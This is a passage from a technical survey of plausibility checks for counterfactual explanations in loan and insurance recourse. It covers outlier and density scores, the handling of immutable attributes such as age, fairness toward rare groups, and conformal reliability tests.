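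Whether a distance of 3.5 is large depends on how far apart customers usually are. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues therefore divide a counterfactual's distance to the nearest real case by that case's distance to its own nearest neighbor (*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, 2019). In our example, the ratio is 3/1 = 3. When they ran two generators on the same flower from a dataset of flower measurements, one counterfactual had a ratio of 0.82 and the other 12.98.

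The local outlier factor (LOF) extends this idea to several neighbors. Amico, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *DCFO*, set out the calculation. Each real row has a $k$-distance, which is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor. The reachability distance from row $a$ to row $b$ is either their actual distance or $b$'s $k$-distance, whichever is larger, so that very close pairs don't distort the result. A row's local density, $\text{lrd}$, is one over its average reachability distance to its $k$ neighbors. The LOF compares the neighbors' densities with the row's own:

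$$\text{LOF}(x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in N_k(x')}\frac{\text{lrd}(z)}{\text{lrd}(x')}.$$

With $k=2$, the average reachability distance is 3.5 for the row at 37 thousand and 1.5 for each of its neighbors, so the LOF is 2.33. A value near 1 means a row's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbors'. A common cutoff is 1.5, so this row counts as an outlier.

Suppose the five customers earn 40, 43, 46, 49 and 52 thousand instead. The average distance to the two nearest rises to 4.5, which looks worse, but the LOF falls to 1.33 and the row passes. The approved customers are now further apart from each other, so a gap of 3 thousand is normal.

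### Isolation-forest depth

An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a row from the rest. Each tree splits the rows at a random threshold on a random feature, then repeats this within each part. Unusual rows tend to end up alone after a few splits, so a low average depth across the trees indicates an outlier. If a tree stops before every row is alone, *PACE* corrects the depth for the number of training rows left in the final group.

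With the original five customers, it takes 3 splits on average to isolate the one at 42 thousand and about 2.1 to isolate the one at 40 thousand. No split falls outside the range of the data, so the row at 37 thousand always follows the same path as the customer at 40 thousand. An income of minus 1,000 would also follow that path and get the same depth. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) also requires every value to lie within the range in the dataset, which would catch this.

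### Estimated probability

A density model estimates how common each possible row is. Normalizing flows, which *DiCoFlex* uses to generate rows, can also estimate this, because their steps are reversible. Suppose a one-step flow turns a standard bell curve $z$ into incomes by $x=42+2z$. This spreads the same probability over twice the width, so

$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)-\log 2.$$

An income of 37 thousand corresponds to $z=-2.5$ and has a log density of −4.7, which makes it less plausible than an income of 42 thousand, whose log density is −1.6. Normalizing flows used in practice chain many learned steps and model all the features jointly.

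Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, use a model that handles categories more naturally. A sum-product network starts with simple distributions for single features. Its product nodes multiply distributions of different features, and its sum nodes take weighted averages over groups of rows. For example, suppose that 70% of customers belong to a group in which 60% have new accounts and 5% earn over 50 thousand. In the other group the shares are 5% and 50%. The network gives a new account with a high income a probability of

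$$0.7(0.60\times0.05)+0.3(0.05\times0.50)=0.0285.$$

Ignoring the groups and multiplying the overall shares, 43.5% and 18.5%, would give 8.0%, nearly three times as much.

### Reconstruction error

As in the plausibility version of *NICE*, an autoencoder's rebuilding error can reveal an unusual row. With encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, the error is

$$\text{error}(x')=\lVert x'-D(E(x'))\rVert^2.$$

Suppose income and account age usually rise together, and both are measured in standard deviations above the average. A very simple autoencoder could store only the mean of a row's two values and use it for both features when rebuilding the row. It would rebuild (2, 2) exactly but turn (2, −1) into (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 4.5. However, the row (20, 20) would also have zero error, although no customer is anywhere near it.

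*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) uses a variational autoencoder, which also models how common each code is. The score is a lower bound on the row's log probability, so it can be low for an extreme code even when the decoder rebuilds the row well.

### All the data, or only the target class?

The five customers in the example were all approved. Suppose the data also contain three refused applicants who match the row except in income, earning 35, 36 and 36.5 thousand. A check fitted to all eight people gives the row at 37 thousand an LOF of 0.92, so it passes easily. A check fitted to the approved customers alone still gives it an LOF of 2.33.

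Generators that look for the smallest change often stop just past the threshold, where many of the nearest real people may be applicants who were refused. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* therefore requires the row to be common within the target class, not just in the whole dataset. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) goes further and trains its generator to produce rows that are likely among accepted people and unlikely among denied ones.

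"Target class" can mean the people who actually repaid or the people the predictor approves. *CEL*, a benchmark by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), trains its density model on rows labelled by the predictor, so people approved in error count as part of the approved class. Laugel and colleagues avoid this by using only cases that the predictor classified correctly.

### Hard limits and penalties

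Parmentier and Vidal use an isolation forest as a hard limit in their tree-ensemble method, OCEAN. They train the forest on the target class and set a minimum average depth $\delta$ so that the least typical 10% count as outliers. Every counterfactual must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\text{depth}_t(x')\ge\delta,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of isolation trees. The solver rejects any row below the limit, however close it is to the applicant. Some real approved customers would fail too, because the limit excludes a tenth of them by design.

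A penalty makes implausible rows less attractive without forbidding them. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, introduce a method called PPCEF, which adds the penalty

$$\max\big(\delta-p(x'\mid y'),\,0\big)$$

to the distance, where $y'$ is the target class. The penalty disappears once the density reaches $\delta$, which they set at the median for the training data. That is much stricter than OCEAN's limit, since about half of the real rows fall below it. With a large enough weight, a penalty acts almost like a hard limit. *ACE* (2025) makes the penalty infinite for any row that fails its LOF test, which removes the difference altogether.

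Other researchers calculate plausibility only after the generator has finished, so the score does not affect the search. The table shows how several works use these checks.

| Work | Check | Fitted to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liedeker and colleagues | Distance to 5 nearest rows | All the data | Score afterwards |
| Laugel and colleagues | Distance ratio | Target class | Score afterwards |
| *ACE* | Local outlier factor | All the data | Hard limit |
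| Parmentier and Vidal | Isolation forest | Target class | Hard limit |
| Wielopolski and colleagues | Normalizing flow | Each class separately | Penalty |
| Němeček and colleagues | Sum-product network | All the data, with the class as an extra feature | Hard limit or penalty |
| Duell and Fan | Variational autoencoder | All the data | Penalty |

### Scores that cannot be compared

A more plausible counterfactual has a lower LOF but a higher log density. The same check can also appear on different scales. *ACE* uses software that reverses the sign of the LOF, so its cutoff is −1.5, while *CONFEX* (2025) reports only +1 for plausible rows and −1 for implausible ones. Log density depends on the units. Measuring incomes in pounds rather than thousands of pounds lowers the log density at an income of £37,000 from −4.7 to −11.6 for the same customers. Němeček and colleagues point out that LOF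 depends on the size of the dataset.

The checks can rank methods in opposite orders, so converting the scores to a common scale wouldn't solve the problem. Wielopolski and colleagues report the following averages for a logistic regression. Their isolation-forest score is positive for normal rows and negative for outliers.

| Dataset | Method | LOF | Isolation forest | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
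| Artificial clusters | Copying values from real cases | 1.02 | 0.03 | −35.5 |
| Artificial clusters | Artelt and Hammer | 2.11 | −0.07 | −3.5 |
| Audit records | Artelt and Hammer | 409 million | 0.10 | −3,586 |
| Audit records | PPCEF | 42.5 million | 0.08 | 51.6 |

On the artificial clusters, copying from real cases scores better on LOF and the isolation forest, while the method of Artelt and Hammer scores better on log density. On the audit records, PPCEF has an excellent density but a LOF in the millions. Such values can occur when a row's neighbors are exact duplicates of other rows, which makes the neighbors' estimated density almost infinite.

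A fair comparison of methods therefore needs one check, fitted once to the same data and applied to all of them.

### What a plausible row leaves open

A 24-year-old applicant cannot soon become a 57-year-old customer, however common such customers are, yet some papers describe a row in a dense region as "realistic and feasible". *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) explicitly excludes plausibility from its definition of feasibility. Markou and colleagues also observe that realistic, low-cost counterfactuals are often infeasible. How the checks should treat attributes that no applicant can change is a separate problem.

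A plausible end point also does not imply a plausible route. The density-guided method generates a continuous path but in practice applies its density penalty only to the final row, because checking every step takes too much computation. Even a path that stayed in dense regions throughout would not show how individuals actually change over time, since that requires repeated observations of the same people.

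A model can also give a plausible row the target outcome for a reason that the data doesn't support. Laugel and colleagues test for this with a property called connectedness. A counterfactual is connected if a chain of small steps links it to a real case of the target class and the model gives the target outcome at every step. They deliberately trained a classifier on the flower data with a setting that created small regions containing no training cases, and 17.8% of the counterfactuals were unconnected. An unconnected counterfactual can still lie close to a real case, so a distance check may not detect it.

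The model affects how plausible its counterfactuals are. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses counterfactuals while training the model, which reduced a measure of implausibility by about 10% on three tabular datasets but had no significant effect on Adult. A poor score may therefore be due to a flaw in the model, which a developer will miss if they discard every implausible counterfactual.

The checks may not match what people consider plausible. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) criticized researchers for using similarity as a stand-in for plausibility without evidence from human ratings. Liedeker and colleagues have since asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on plausibility and four other qualities. Distance to the nearest training rows had a correlation below 0.1 with the combined rating. Only one measure correlated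 significantly with that rating (0.31), a score that compares the counterfactual's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. The study used a single generator and could reliably detect only large effects within each dataset.

### The price in distance

More plausible counterfactuals usually require larger changes, but how much larger depends on the method and the data. The *CEL* benchmark tested 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data splits and predictive models. Among the methods that explain individual decisions, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, but they were only moderately plausible. PPCEF came second for closeness and was among the most plausible, so a method can do well on both. However, the benchmark measures plausibility with the same kind of flow that PPCEF optimizes, which probably favors PPCEF. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations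 for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) found the usual trade-off in time series, where its counterfactuals did well on three outlier checks but lay further from the originals.

Parmentier and Vidal's results show the price most directly, because they ran the same exact solver with and without the limit.

| Dataset | Plausible without the limit | Cost without the limit | Cost with the limit |
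|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 55% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Credit-card default | 0% | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| German credit | 25% | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Student performance | 40% | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| Online news | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On German credit the required change grew more than twelvefold, while on online news the limit made no difference because every counterfactual already satisfied it. Parmentier and Vidal reject the word "trade-off", arguing that a nearby but misleading target may help nobody. Their argument is convincing for a row that no customer could resemble, but less convincing near the cutoff, where the limit also excludes real approved customers and an applicant may face a much larger change only because the developer chose 10% rather than 5%.

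Stricter limits can also leave people without a counterfactual. Němeček and colleagues compared a light penalty with a hard limit at the median likelihood, giving the solver two minutes per person. On Give Me Some Credit, the penalty version found a valid counterfactual for everyone, while the hard limit found one for only 60%. The average distance was 5.9 with the penalty and 11.0 with the limit, although the second figure covers only the people for whom the search succeeded. On German credit, the distance was 4.4 with both methods. Němeček and colleagues also cite a user study in which people preferred closer counterfactuals to more plausible ones.

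## Should a plausibility check judge the attributes a person cannot change?

A strict plausibility limit can leave someone without a counterfactual because of their age rather than their finances. Suppose a bank has very few customers over 75. A 78-year-old applicant can change their income and their loans, but every row they can reach in the near future has an age of about 78. If that age alone is unusual enough to fail the check, no change to their finances will produce a counterfactual that passes, even a change that is typical of people their age.

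A developer can treat the fixed attributes in four ways.

| Policy | What the check measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *Joint plausibility* | How common the whole row is, fixed attributes included | Rare people can fail whatever they do |
| Ignoring fixed attributes | How common the changeable features are among everyone | Impossible combinations can pass |
| *Conditional plausibility* | How common the changeable features are among people who share the fixed attributes | The data may contain few such people |
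| Comparison with the factual | Whether the new row is at least as common as the person's present one | The standard depends on where the person starts |

Many generators hold immutable attributes fixed but still score the plausibility of the whole row. Furman and colleagues mask immutable features in CounterFlowNet but calculate the local outlier factor on the complete row. *GradCFA* (2026), a method for explaining neural networks, replaces each fixed feature with the person's own value and measures plausibility by the distance to the nearest real rows. Ezzeddine and colleagues let people specify which features they are willing to change, but their autoencoder check covers the entire counterfactual.

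### One candidate, four results

Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *COUNTARFACTUALS*, give formulas for both joint and conditional plausibility. They use an adversarial random forest, which trains decision trees to separate real rows from synthetic ones and improves the synthetic rows until the trees can no longer do so. Each leaf of the finished trees contains similar rows, and the features within a leaf are roughly independent. The density of a row is therefore a weighted sum over leaves:

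$$\hat p(x)=\sum_l \pi_l\prod_j \hat p_{l,j}(x_j),$$

where $\pi_l$ is the leaf's share of the data and $\hat p_{l,j}$ is the distribution of feature $j$ within the leaf. To condition on a fixed value, the method raises the weight of leaves in which that value is common and lowers the weight of the others.

Here is an invented example with two leaves.

| Leaf | Share of customers | Under 25 | Income over 50 thousand |
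|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 2% | 60% |

Suppose a generator proposes an income over 50 thousand to an applicant under 25 who now earns less. Only 3.2% of customers are under 25 with such an income, so the row's joint plausibility is low. If the check ignores age, the plausibility is 48%, the share of all customers who earn that much. The plausibility conditional on being under 25 is 24%, because leaf A has a weight of 90% and leaf B has 10% in that age group. The proposed row is about a third as common as the applicant's present row, so it would fail a comparison with the factual.

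### The ranking stays the same, but the threshold moves

Let $m$ stand for the changeable features and $f$ for the fixed ones. The definition of conditional probability gives

$$\log p(m,f)=\log p(f)+\log p(m\mid f).$$

All of one person's permitted candidates contain the same $f$, so the first term is the same for all of them, and joint and conditional plausibility rank them identically. This follows mathematically for any model that assigns a proper probability to every row, such as a normalizing flow or a sum-product network, even if the model estimates those probabilities badly.

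Some methods use only the ranking or the relative probabilities, so for them the choice makes no difference. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* starts with the distribution of approved people and multiplies each row's probability by

$$\exp\big(-\delta\lVert x'-x\rVert_1-\nu\lVert x'-x\rVert_0\big),$$

which favors small changes to few features. It then removes every row that breaks a restriction and rescales the rest. Rescaling preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted rows, so the rarity of the person's fixed attributes cancels out.

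A fixed threshold is different. If a row needs a joint probability of at least $t$, then

$$p(m\mid f)\ge\frac{t}{p(f)},$$

so people with rarer attributes face a stricter test. Suppose 95% of customers belong to one group and 5% to another, and the threshold is 0.02.

| Group's share | Candidate's probability within the group | Joint probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.0285 | Passes |
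| 5% | 0.30 | 0.0150 | Fails |

The rejected candidate is ten times as common within its group as the accepted one. Members of the large group need a conditional probability of only 0.021 to pass, while those of the small group need 0.40. If a group makes up less than 2% of customers, nobody in it can pass.

Fitting the check to approved people can make this worse. Suppose people under 25 make up 10% of applicants but only 4% of approved ones. With the same threshold, they need a conditional probability of 0.20 if the check is fitted to all applicants and 0.50 if it is fitted only to approved ones. Past refusals would then make it harder for young people to get advice.

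A penalty can have the opposite effect. PPCEF, for example, penalizes a row by the amount its density falls short of a target. If a candidate's probability within its group rises by 0.10, the penalty falls by 0.095 in the large group but by only 0.005 in the small one. Plausibility therefore has much less weight relative to distance for members of the small group, and the generator may return a closer but less plausible row. A penalty on the log density avoids this because the fixed attributes add the same amount to every candidate's penalty.

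### A 78-year-old who always fails

For continuous data with a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution, one common check uses the squared Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a row lies from the average in standard deviations, after allowing for correlations. With one fixed and one changeable feature, it splits into two parts:

$$D^2=\left(\frac{f-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}\right)^2+\left(\frac{m-\mu_{m\mid f}}{\sigma_{m\mid f}}\right)^2.$$

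The first part of $D^2$ measures how unusual the fixed attribute is. The second compares the changeable feature with its average and spread among people who share that attribute. For two features, 95% of rows have a $D^2$ of at most 5.99.

Suppose customers have a mean age of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. A 78-year-old is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, which contributes 3.3² = 10.89. The second part can't be negative, so the row fails whatever the value of the other feature.

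Suppose the other feature is the age of the account, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the customer's age. The typical account of a 78-year-old is then 1.98 standard deviations older than average. An account of that age adds nothing to $D^2$, which stays at 10.89. A conditional check uses only the second part, for which the 95% limit is 3.84, so it would accept this account. It would reject an account of average age, because the second part would then be 6.13.

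The joint check is also stricter for people whose age is only moderately unusual. At 65, the first part is 4, which leaves 1.99 for the account. The account can then be at most 1.41 conditional standard deviations from its typical value, compared with 2.45 for a 45-year-old.

These examples show what a threshold can do, but not how often it does so in practice. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) raises the same concern about ethnicity. If a predictive model includes ethnicity, the data may be denser around the majority, and density constraints may produce worse explanations for minorities. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it.

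Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, studied robust recourse, which is advice that should remain valid after a lender updates its model. Across 39 datasets and 7,020 runs, they found that stronger robustness requirements push people towards regions that mostly reflect majority behavior, which widens disparities between groups. They identified these regions by subtracting the density of people with unfavorable outcomes from the density of people with favorable ones. Both densities tend to be low around a person with rare fixed attributes, so the difference is probably small too, and requiring a large difference would have much the same effect as a joint threshold. However, the experiments tested robustness, not plausibility checks, so they are only indirect evidence about the four policies.

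### Outlier scores do not split into two parts

The argument about rankings depends on a probability that splits into a fixed part and a changeable part. Most outlier scores do not split this way, so an unusual age can also change the order of a person's candidates.

A plausibility check could measure the distance to the nearest approved customer, counting a year of age the same as a thousand in income. Suppose the approved customers nearest to a 24-year-old applicant are another 24-year-old who earns 40 thousand and a 30-year-old who earns 50 thousand.

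| Proposed income | Distance to the 24-year-old | Distance to the 30-year-old | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 thousand | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 50 thousand | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The whole-row check prefers 50 thousand because it matches an older customer's income. A check limited to 24-year-olds would prefer 47 thousand.

The local outlier factor (LOF) has the same problem, because a row's neighbors depend on its fixed and changeable features together. In CounterFlowNet, the plausibility part of the reward is $\exp(1-\text{LOF})$ whenever the LOF is above 1. The network samples rows in proportion to their reward, so if the reward used a probability instead, the probability of the fixed features, $p(f)$, would cancel out because all of a person's candidates share it. The LOF has no separate factor for age, so an unusual age can affect which incomes the network proposes.

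An isolation forest has a different weakness. If a split on age leaves the 78-year-old alone in a branch, the tree stops splitting that branch. It then gives a sensible income and an absurd one the same depth, unless an earlier split separated them.

Autoencoders can favor the wrong values altogether. Consider again the simple autoencoder that stores only the mean of two features. If the features are age and account age, a 78-year-old's row has an error of

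$$\frac{(3.3-a)^2}{2},$$

where $a$ is the account's age in standard deviations above average. The error is smallest when $a$ is 3.3, although the typical value for a 78-year-old in the Gaussian example was 1.98.

Amico and colleagues use the local outlier factor (LOF) to look for the smallest change that turns an outlier into an ordinary row, altering only features that the person can change. If someone's age alone makes them an outlier, there is no useful change for the method to find.

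### Ignoring age admits impossible rows

The simplest way to stop penalizing unusual ages is to leave age out of the check. But then a 24-year-old with 20 years of employment, who would have had to start work at age 4, can pass because many customers have worked that long.

Without age, the check uses an average over the whole population:

$$p(m)=\sum_f p(f)\,p(m\mid f).$$

This equals the conditional probability only if the changeable features are independent of the fixed ones. Years of employment, savings and the age of an account all depend on a person's age. In slides from February 2026, Redelmeier and colleagues give the example of a 17-year-old widowed professor, a counterfactual that is unrealistic only because of the age.

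Ignoring fixed attributes doesn't always help people whose fixed attributes are rare. Suppose an applicant belongs to a group that makes up 5% of customers, and a candidate has a probability of 0.30 in that group and 0.001 among the other 95%. The candidate's overall probability is about 0.016, so it fails a threshold of 0.02 even though it is common in the applicant's group.

### Comparing the candidate with the factual

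The fourth policy accepts a candidate $m'$ if the new row is at least as probable as the person's present row. The fixed attributes cancel out:

$$p(m',f)\ge p(m,f)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(m'\mid f)\ge p(m\mid f).$$

A 78-year-old can pass this test even if the bank has hardly any customers of that age, and the developer doesn't need to choose a threshold. With an outlier score, the effect of the unusual age doesn't cancel exactly, but it is present on both sides of the comparison.

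However, the standard depends too much on the person's starting point. Someone with eight open loans and no income can pass with a row that is only slightly less strange. Someone whose finances are very ordinary for their age, like the applicant under 25 in the two-leaf example, may have no approved row that is equally common. Fitting the check to approved people would relax the test, perhaps too far, because a refused applicant's current row may be so rare among them that almost anything passes. The comparison is more useful as a safeguard than as the main test. For instance, a developer could keep the main test from rejecting any row that is more typical than the person's current one.

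### Sampling given the fixed attributes

Conditional plausibility is usually the best basis for advice, because it compares the applicant with people under the same restrictions. MCCE, the 2021 method that samples new rows with the fixed values already in place, builds this comparison into the generator. Redelmeier and colleagues aim for counterfactuals with $p(m\mid f)>\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is some small positive number. The distribution of many features together is hard to estimate, so they break it into steps with one new feature each:

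$$p(m_1,\ldots,m_q\mid f)=p(m_1\mid f)\,p(m_2\mid f,m_1)\cdots p(m_q\mid f,m_1,\ldots,m_{q-1}).$$

In one example, the applicant is 40, and the number of loans and the income can change. MCCE first creates many rows with the age set to 40. For each row, it draws a number of loans from the distribution at that age, then an income from the distribution for people of that age with that many loans. The resulting rows include one loan with an income of 50, three loans with 45, and one loan with 70.

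A separate decision tree estimates each distribution. The 2021 version uses conditional inference trees, which split the data only where a statistical test detects a difference. To draw an income for a 40-year-old with, say, one loan, the method follows the tree to the matching end node and samples an income from the training rows there.

MCCE drew 50,000 rows for each person in the main benchmark. It discarded those without the target outcome, kept the ones with the fewest changes, and returned the one nearest to the person's original row. The version in the 2026 slides also conditions on the target decision while sampling, so most rows it draws already have the target outcome.

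This last selection step weakens the link with plausibility. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 draws will appear about five times in 50,000, and the filter may choose it because it requires few changes. The procedure doesn't calculate $p(m\mid f)$ for the row it returns, so $\epsilon$ is a goal and not an enforced minimum. A developer who wants a guarantee would have to estimate this probability for each row and reject those below $\epsilon$.

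Redelmeier and colleagues also evaluated MCCE with a whole-row check, the average distance to the five nearest training rows, where lower is better. On Give Me Some Credit, FACE scored 0.04, REVISE and C-CHVAE scored 0.06, and MCCE scored 0.12. But the first three changed age for almost everyone, and MCCE never changed it. A method that can turn a 78-year-old into a 50-year-old can reach more of the regions where training rows are dense, so a whole-row check can give better scores to methods that break the restriction. MCCE also selects for few changes, which probably explains part of the gap. The simple filter that returns real customers of the same age scored 0.07.

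The slides give an example with a dataset of 768 medical records and a model that predicts the onset of diabetes within five years. One patient is 58, has had 12 pregnancies and has a predicted probability of 0.948. MCCE keeps her age, number of pregnancies and genetic risk score fixed. Its counterfactual lowers several features together: glucose from 140 to 114, insulin from 325 to 102.5, body mass index from 39.2 to 30.0 and a skinfold measurement from 43 to 18. These changes reduce the predicted probability to 0.166.

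Few, if any, of the 768 patients are likely to share all three of this patient's fixed values. A tree therefore pools patients when the data give no reason to separate them, such as those aged 50 and 58. This is sensible with so little data, but the comparison group then includes people with different fixed attributes.

### ImmutableVCNet

*VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) uses a conditional autoencoder, which receives some information separately from the latent code, in this case the predicted probabilities of the outcomes. The encoder and decoder both receive these probabilities while they learn to rebuild real rows, so the latent code can mainly represent the person's other characteristics.

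Suppose the model gives an applicant an 80% probability of refusal and a 20% probability of approval. VCNet encodes the applicant's row with these probabilities, then decodes the same code with the probabilities changed to 0% and 100%. Without any search, this produces a row that should resemble the applicant's but be plausible for an approved customer. But the decoder rebuilds the entire row, so the applicant's age can change.

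Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2026) extend the method to immutable features in *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations*. They report that the new version, ImmutableVCNet, has significant benefits in generating realistic counterfactuals. Conditional autoencoders are well suited to this task because a developer can supply age alongside the outcome, as C-CHVAE does with its immutable attributes. The decoder can then learn which finances are common among approved people of each age.

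A plausibility check should test more than whether a row is realistic for the target class, because a row can be typical of approved customers in general but very unusual for an approved 24-year-old.

### How many attributes should the comparison group share?

Exact matching quickly leaves too few people to compare. Sixty possible ages, two sexes and five categories of race make 600 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people would average about 17 people per combination, with far fewer in the rare ones. If only ten people match, there is a 35% chance that none of them has a characteristic found in 10% of such people. A check that treats anything absent from the matching group as implausible would often reject reasonable advice.

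A developer can widen the age range, drop the less relevant attributes or use a model that also uses data from similar groups. Age is usually worth keeping, because it strictly limits features such as years of employment.

Conditioning on race or sex is harder to justify. Suppose 10% of men in the data have a well-paid occupation but only 1% of women do. A conditional threshold of 0.02 would let the generator recommend this occupation to men but not to women. The difference reflects who has held the occupation, which is weak evidence about what an individual woman can achieve. Judging the joint plausibility of the whole row does not solve the problem, because it would also rank the occupation lower for women.

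There is also a case for taking a person's group into account. Ganesh and colleagues cite Yetukuri and colleagues, who recommend directing people towards favorable examples from their own group. Such examples may show what has worked for people who face similar obstacles, but limiting a generator's recommendations to them could preserve those obstacles. A reasonable compromise is to condition on age, ignore race and sex when deciding what is plausible, and let applicants rule out steps they cannot take.

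### The case for judging the whole row

One good reason to be cautious about people with rare attributes is that the predictive model may be unreliable for them. If the training data contain only four 78-year-olds, the model's prediction for a fifth depends mostly on data from younger people. A joint check would at least flag the row, whereas a conditional check can pass it because the proposed finances are ordinary for a 78-year-old.

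An unreliable prediction can still determine the decision. If the lender's current model approves the counterfactual, an applicant who reaches that row will get the loan even if the model is wrong about the risk. The harm comes later if the borrower can't repay or the lender retrains the model before the applicant returns.

The applicant was also 78 when the model made the original refusal, so if that age is too unusual for reliable advice, it may also be too unusual for a reliable refusal. Rejecting every counterfactual would hide this problem from the applicant and leave the refusal in place. It would be better to show the advice with a warning that the model is uncertain, or to have a person review the decision.

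Low density is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. A model may predict well for a rare person if the relationships it has learned hold at every age, and badly for a common type of customer if similar people often have different outcomes. A developer worried about unreliable predictions should therefore measure their reliability directly.

### An insurance study that tests reliability separately

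Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, set three requirements for a recommendation to an insurance policyholder. It must meet the target according to the model, leave immutable features unchanged, and be reliable, meaning that the actual outcome is also likely to meet the target. They treat plausibility as desirable but not required.

Their version of the What-If Tool's method looks for a real policyholder with similar fixed attributes.

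1. It keeps training rows that match the person exactly on every immutable category, such as sex.
2. It requires immutable numbers, such as age, to lie within a chosen tolerance of the person's own.
3. It replaces those numbers with the person's exact values.
4. It runs the model again to check that the row still meets the target.

If no row matches, the method accepts the rows that share the most immutable categories. Fernandes Machado and Huang apply the same matching to the starting point for *NICE*, which then copies only features that the person can change.

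This approximates conditional plausibility, but the result depends on the tolerance. The default of 0.3 allows numbers to differ by up to 30%, so a 24-year-old can match anyone from 17 to 31. In lending, a 31-year-old's 13 years of employment would then count as plausible for the 24-year-old, who would have had to start work at 11. Fernandes Machado and Huang recommend the smallest tolerance that leaves any candidates, and suggest that a separate tolerance for each feature might work better.

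To test reliability, they use conformal prediction, which estimates a range for the actual outcome from the model's past errors. They train the model on 60% of the data and measure its errors on another 30%, scaling each error by an estimate of how variable outcomes are for similar people. The upper end of the range for a counterfactual $x'$ is

$$h(x')+q\,\hat\sigma(x'),$$

where $h$ is the model's prediction, $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated variability, and $q$ is large enough to cover 80% of the scaled errors. A recommendation passes if this upper end is no higher than the target.

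The main comparison used 98,058 synthetic car-insurance policies, designed to reproduce the statistical properties of data from a Canadian program that monitored driving. Drivers could change their rush-hour driving, extreme acceleration and extreme braking. Their age, sex, region, credit score, car's age and length of coverage stayed fixed. One driver had a predicted claim frequency of 22% a year and a target of 20%.

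| Change | Predicted frequency | Upper end of the 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme acceleration | 18% | 35% |
| No extreme acceleration or braking | 12% | 24% |
| No rush-hour driving or extreme braking | 10% | 20% |
| Morning instead of evening rush hour, no extreme acceleration or braking | 7% | 18% |

All four changes meet the target according to the model, but only the last two pass the reliability test.

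Fernandes Machado and Huang then ran four methods on 1,000 drivers. MOC is a genetic algorithm that balances validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility.

| Method | Valid | Reliable at 80% | Reliable at 95% | Distance to nearest real row | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-If | 100% | 3.34% | 1.04% | 0.008 | 1.48 |
| *NICE* | 100% | 3.78% | 1.08% | 0.008 | 1.22 |
| MOC | 74% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.003 | 1.09 |
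| DiCE | 100% | 2.98% | 0.95% | 0.013 | 1.60 |

Only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations were reliable at the 80% level. MOC's recommendations were the most plausible but the least often reliable, so being close to real rows did not guarantee reliability. MOC also made the smallest changes, which probably left many predictions just below the target.

Reliable recommendations changed an average of 2.69 features, compared with 1.40 without the reliability test, and lowered the predicted claim frequency by 61% instead of 26%. These averages partly compare different drivers, because some drivers had no reliable option. Among those who did, the reliable option required between 0.94 and 1.50 more changes on average, depending on the method.

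The range covers actual claims, which depend partly on luck, so a wide range may reflect the randomness of accidents as well as gaps in the training data. The low pass rates therefore do not mean that the model had too little data on nearly all these drivers. A warning about model uncertainty should separate the two sources where possible, because more data on 78-year-olds would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from gaps in the data.

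The formal guarantee is also weaker than "80% reliable" might suggest. It means that at most 20% of the whole population will pass the test but miss the target. If 90% of people pass, at least 78% of those who pass will meet the target, but if only 20% pass, they could all miss it without violating the guarantee. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover the particular recommendation a method selects, because the method searches for favorable predictions rather than drawing at random from the population.

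They also applied the methods to 57,832 real flood-insurance claims from Florida, where the model predicted the damage as a share of the insured value. Uncertainty was so high that no recommendation could pass at the 80% level. For one policyholder, moving some belongings to a higher floor lowered the predicted share from 0.46 to 0.31, but the upper end of the range was 0.56. They therefore selected the recommendations with the lowest upper ends, without requiring them to meet the target.

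A strict reliability test could recreate the problem with joint plausibility. If the model is least certain about people with rare fixed attributes, they will be the most likely to fail the test and receive no advice. Fernandes Machado and Huang leave for future research whether their test demands larger changes from particular kinds of policyholder. Reporting the range with the recommendation would avoid excluding anyone, but Fernandes Machado and Huang consider how to explain confidence levels to people without misleading or overwhelming them an open problem.

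## What happens to age while a person carries out the changes?

The loan applicant would be approved after about 5.6 years of waiting alone, but a search that holds age fixed gives 6.7 years because it counts only the account's growth. A plausibility check that compares the applicant with people of the same age should use the applicant's current age, 24, only for changes that take no time.

Closing both loans today would cut the wait to about 1.4 years. If repaying them takes two years, the applicant won't have to wait any longer after that. The table shows the raise, in thousands, that the applicant would need at different times.

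| Years from now | Age | Account years | Raise with 2 loans open | Raise with 1 loan open | Raise with no loans open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 | 26.8 | 16.8 | 6.8 |
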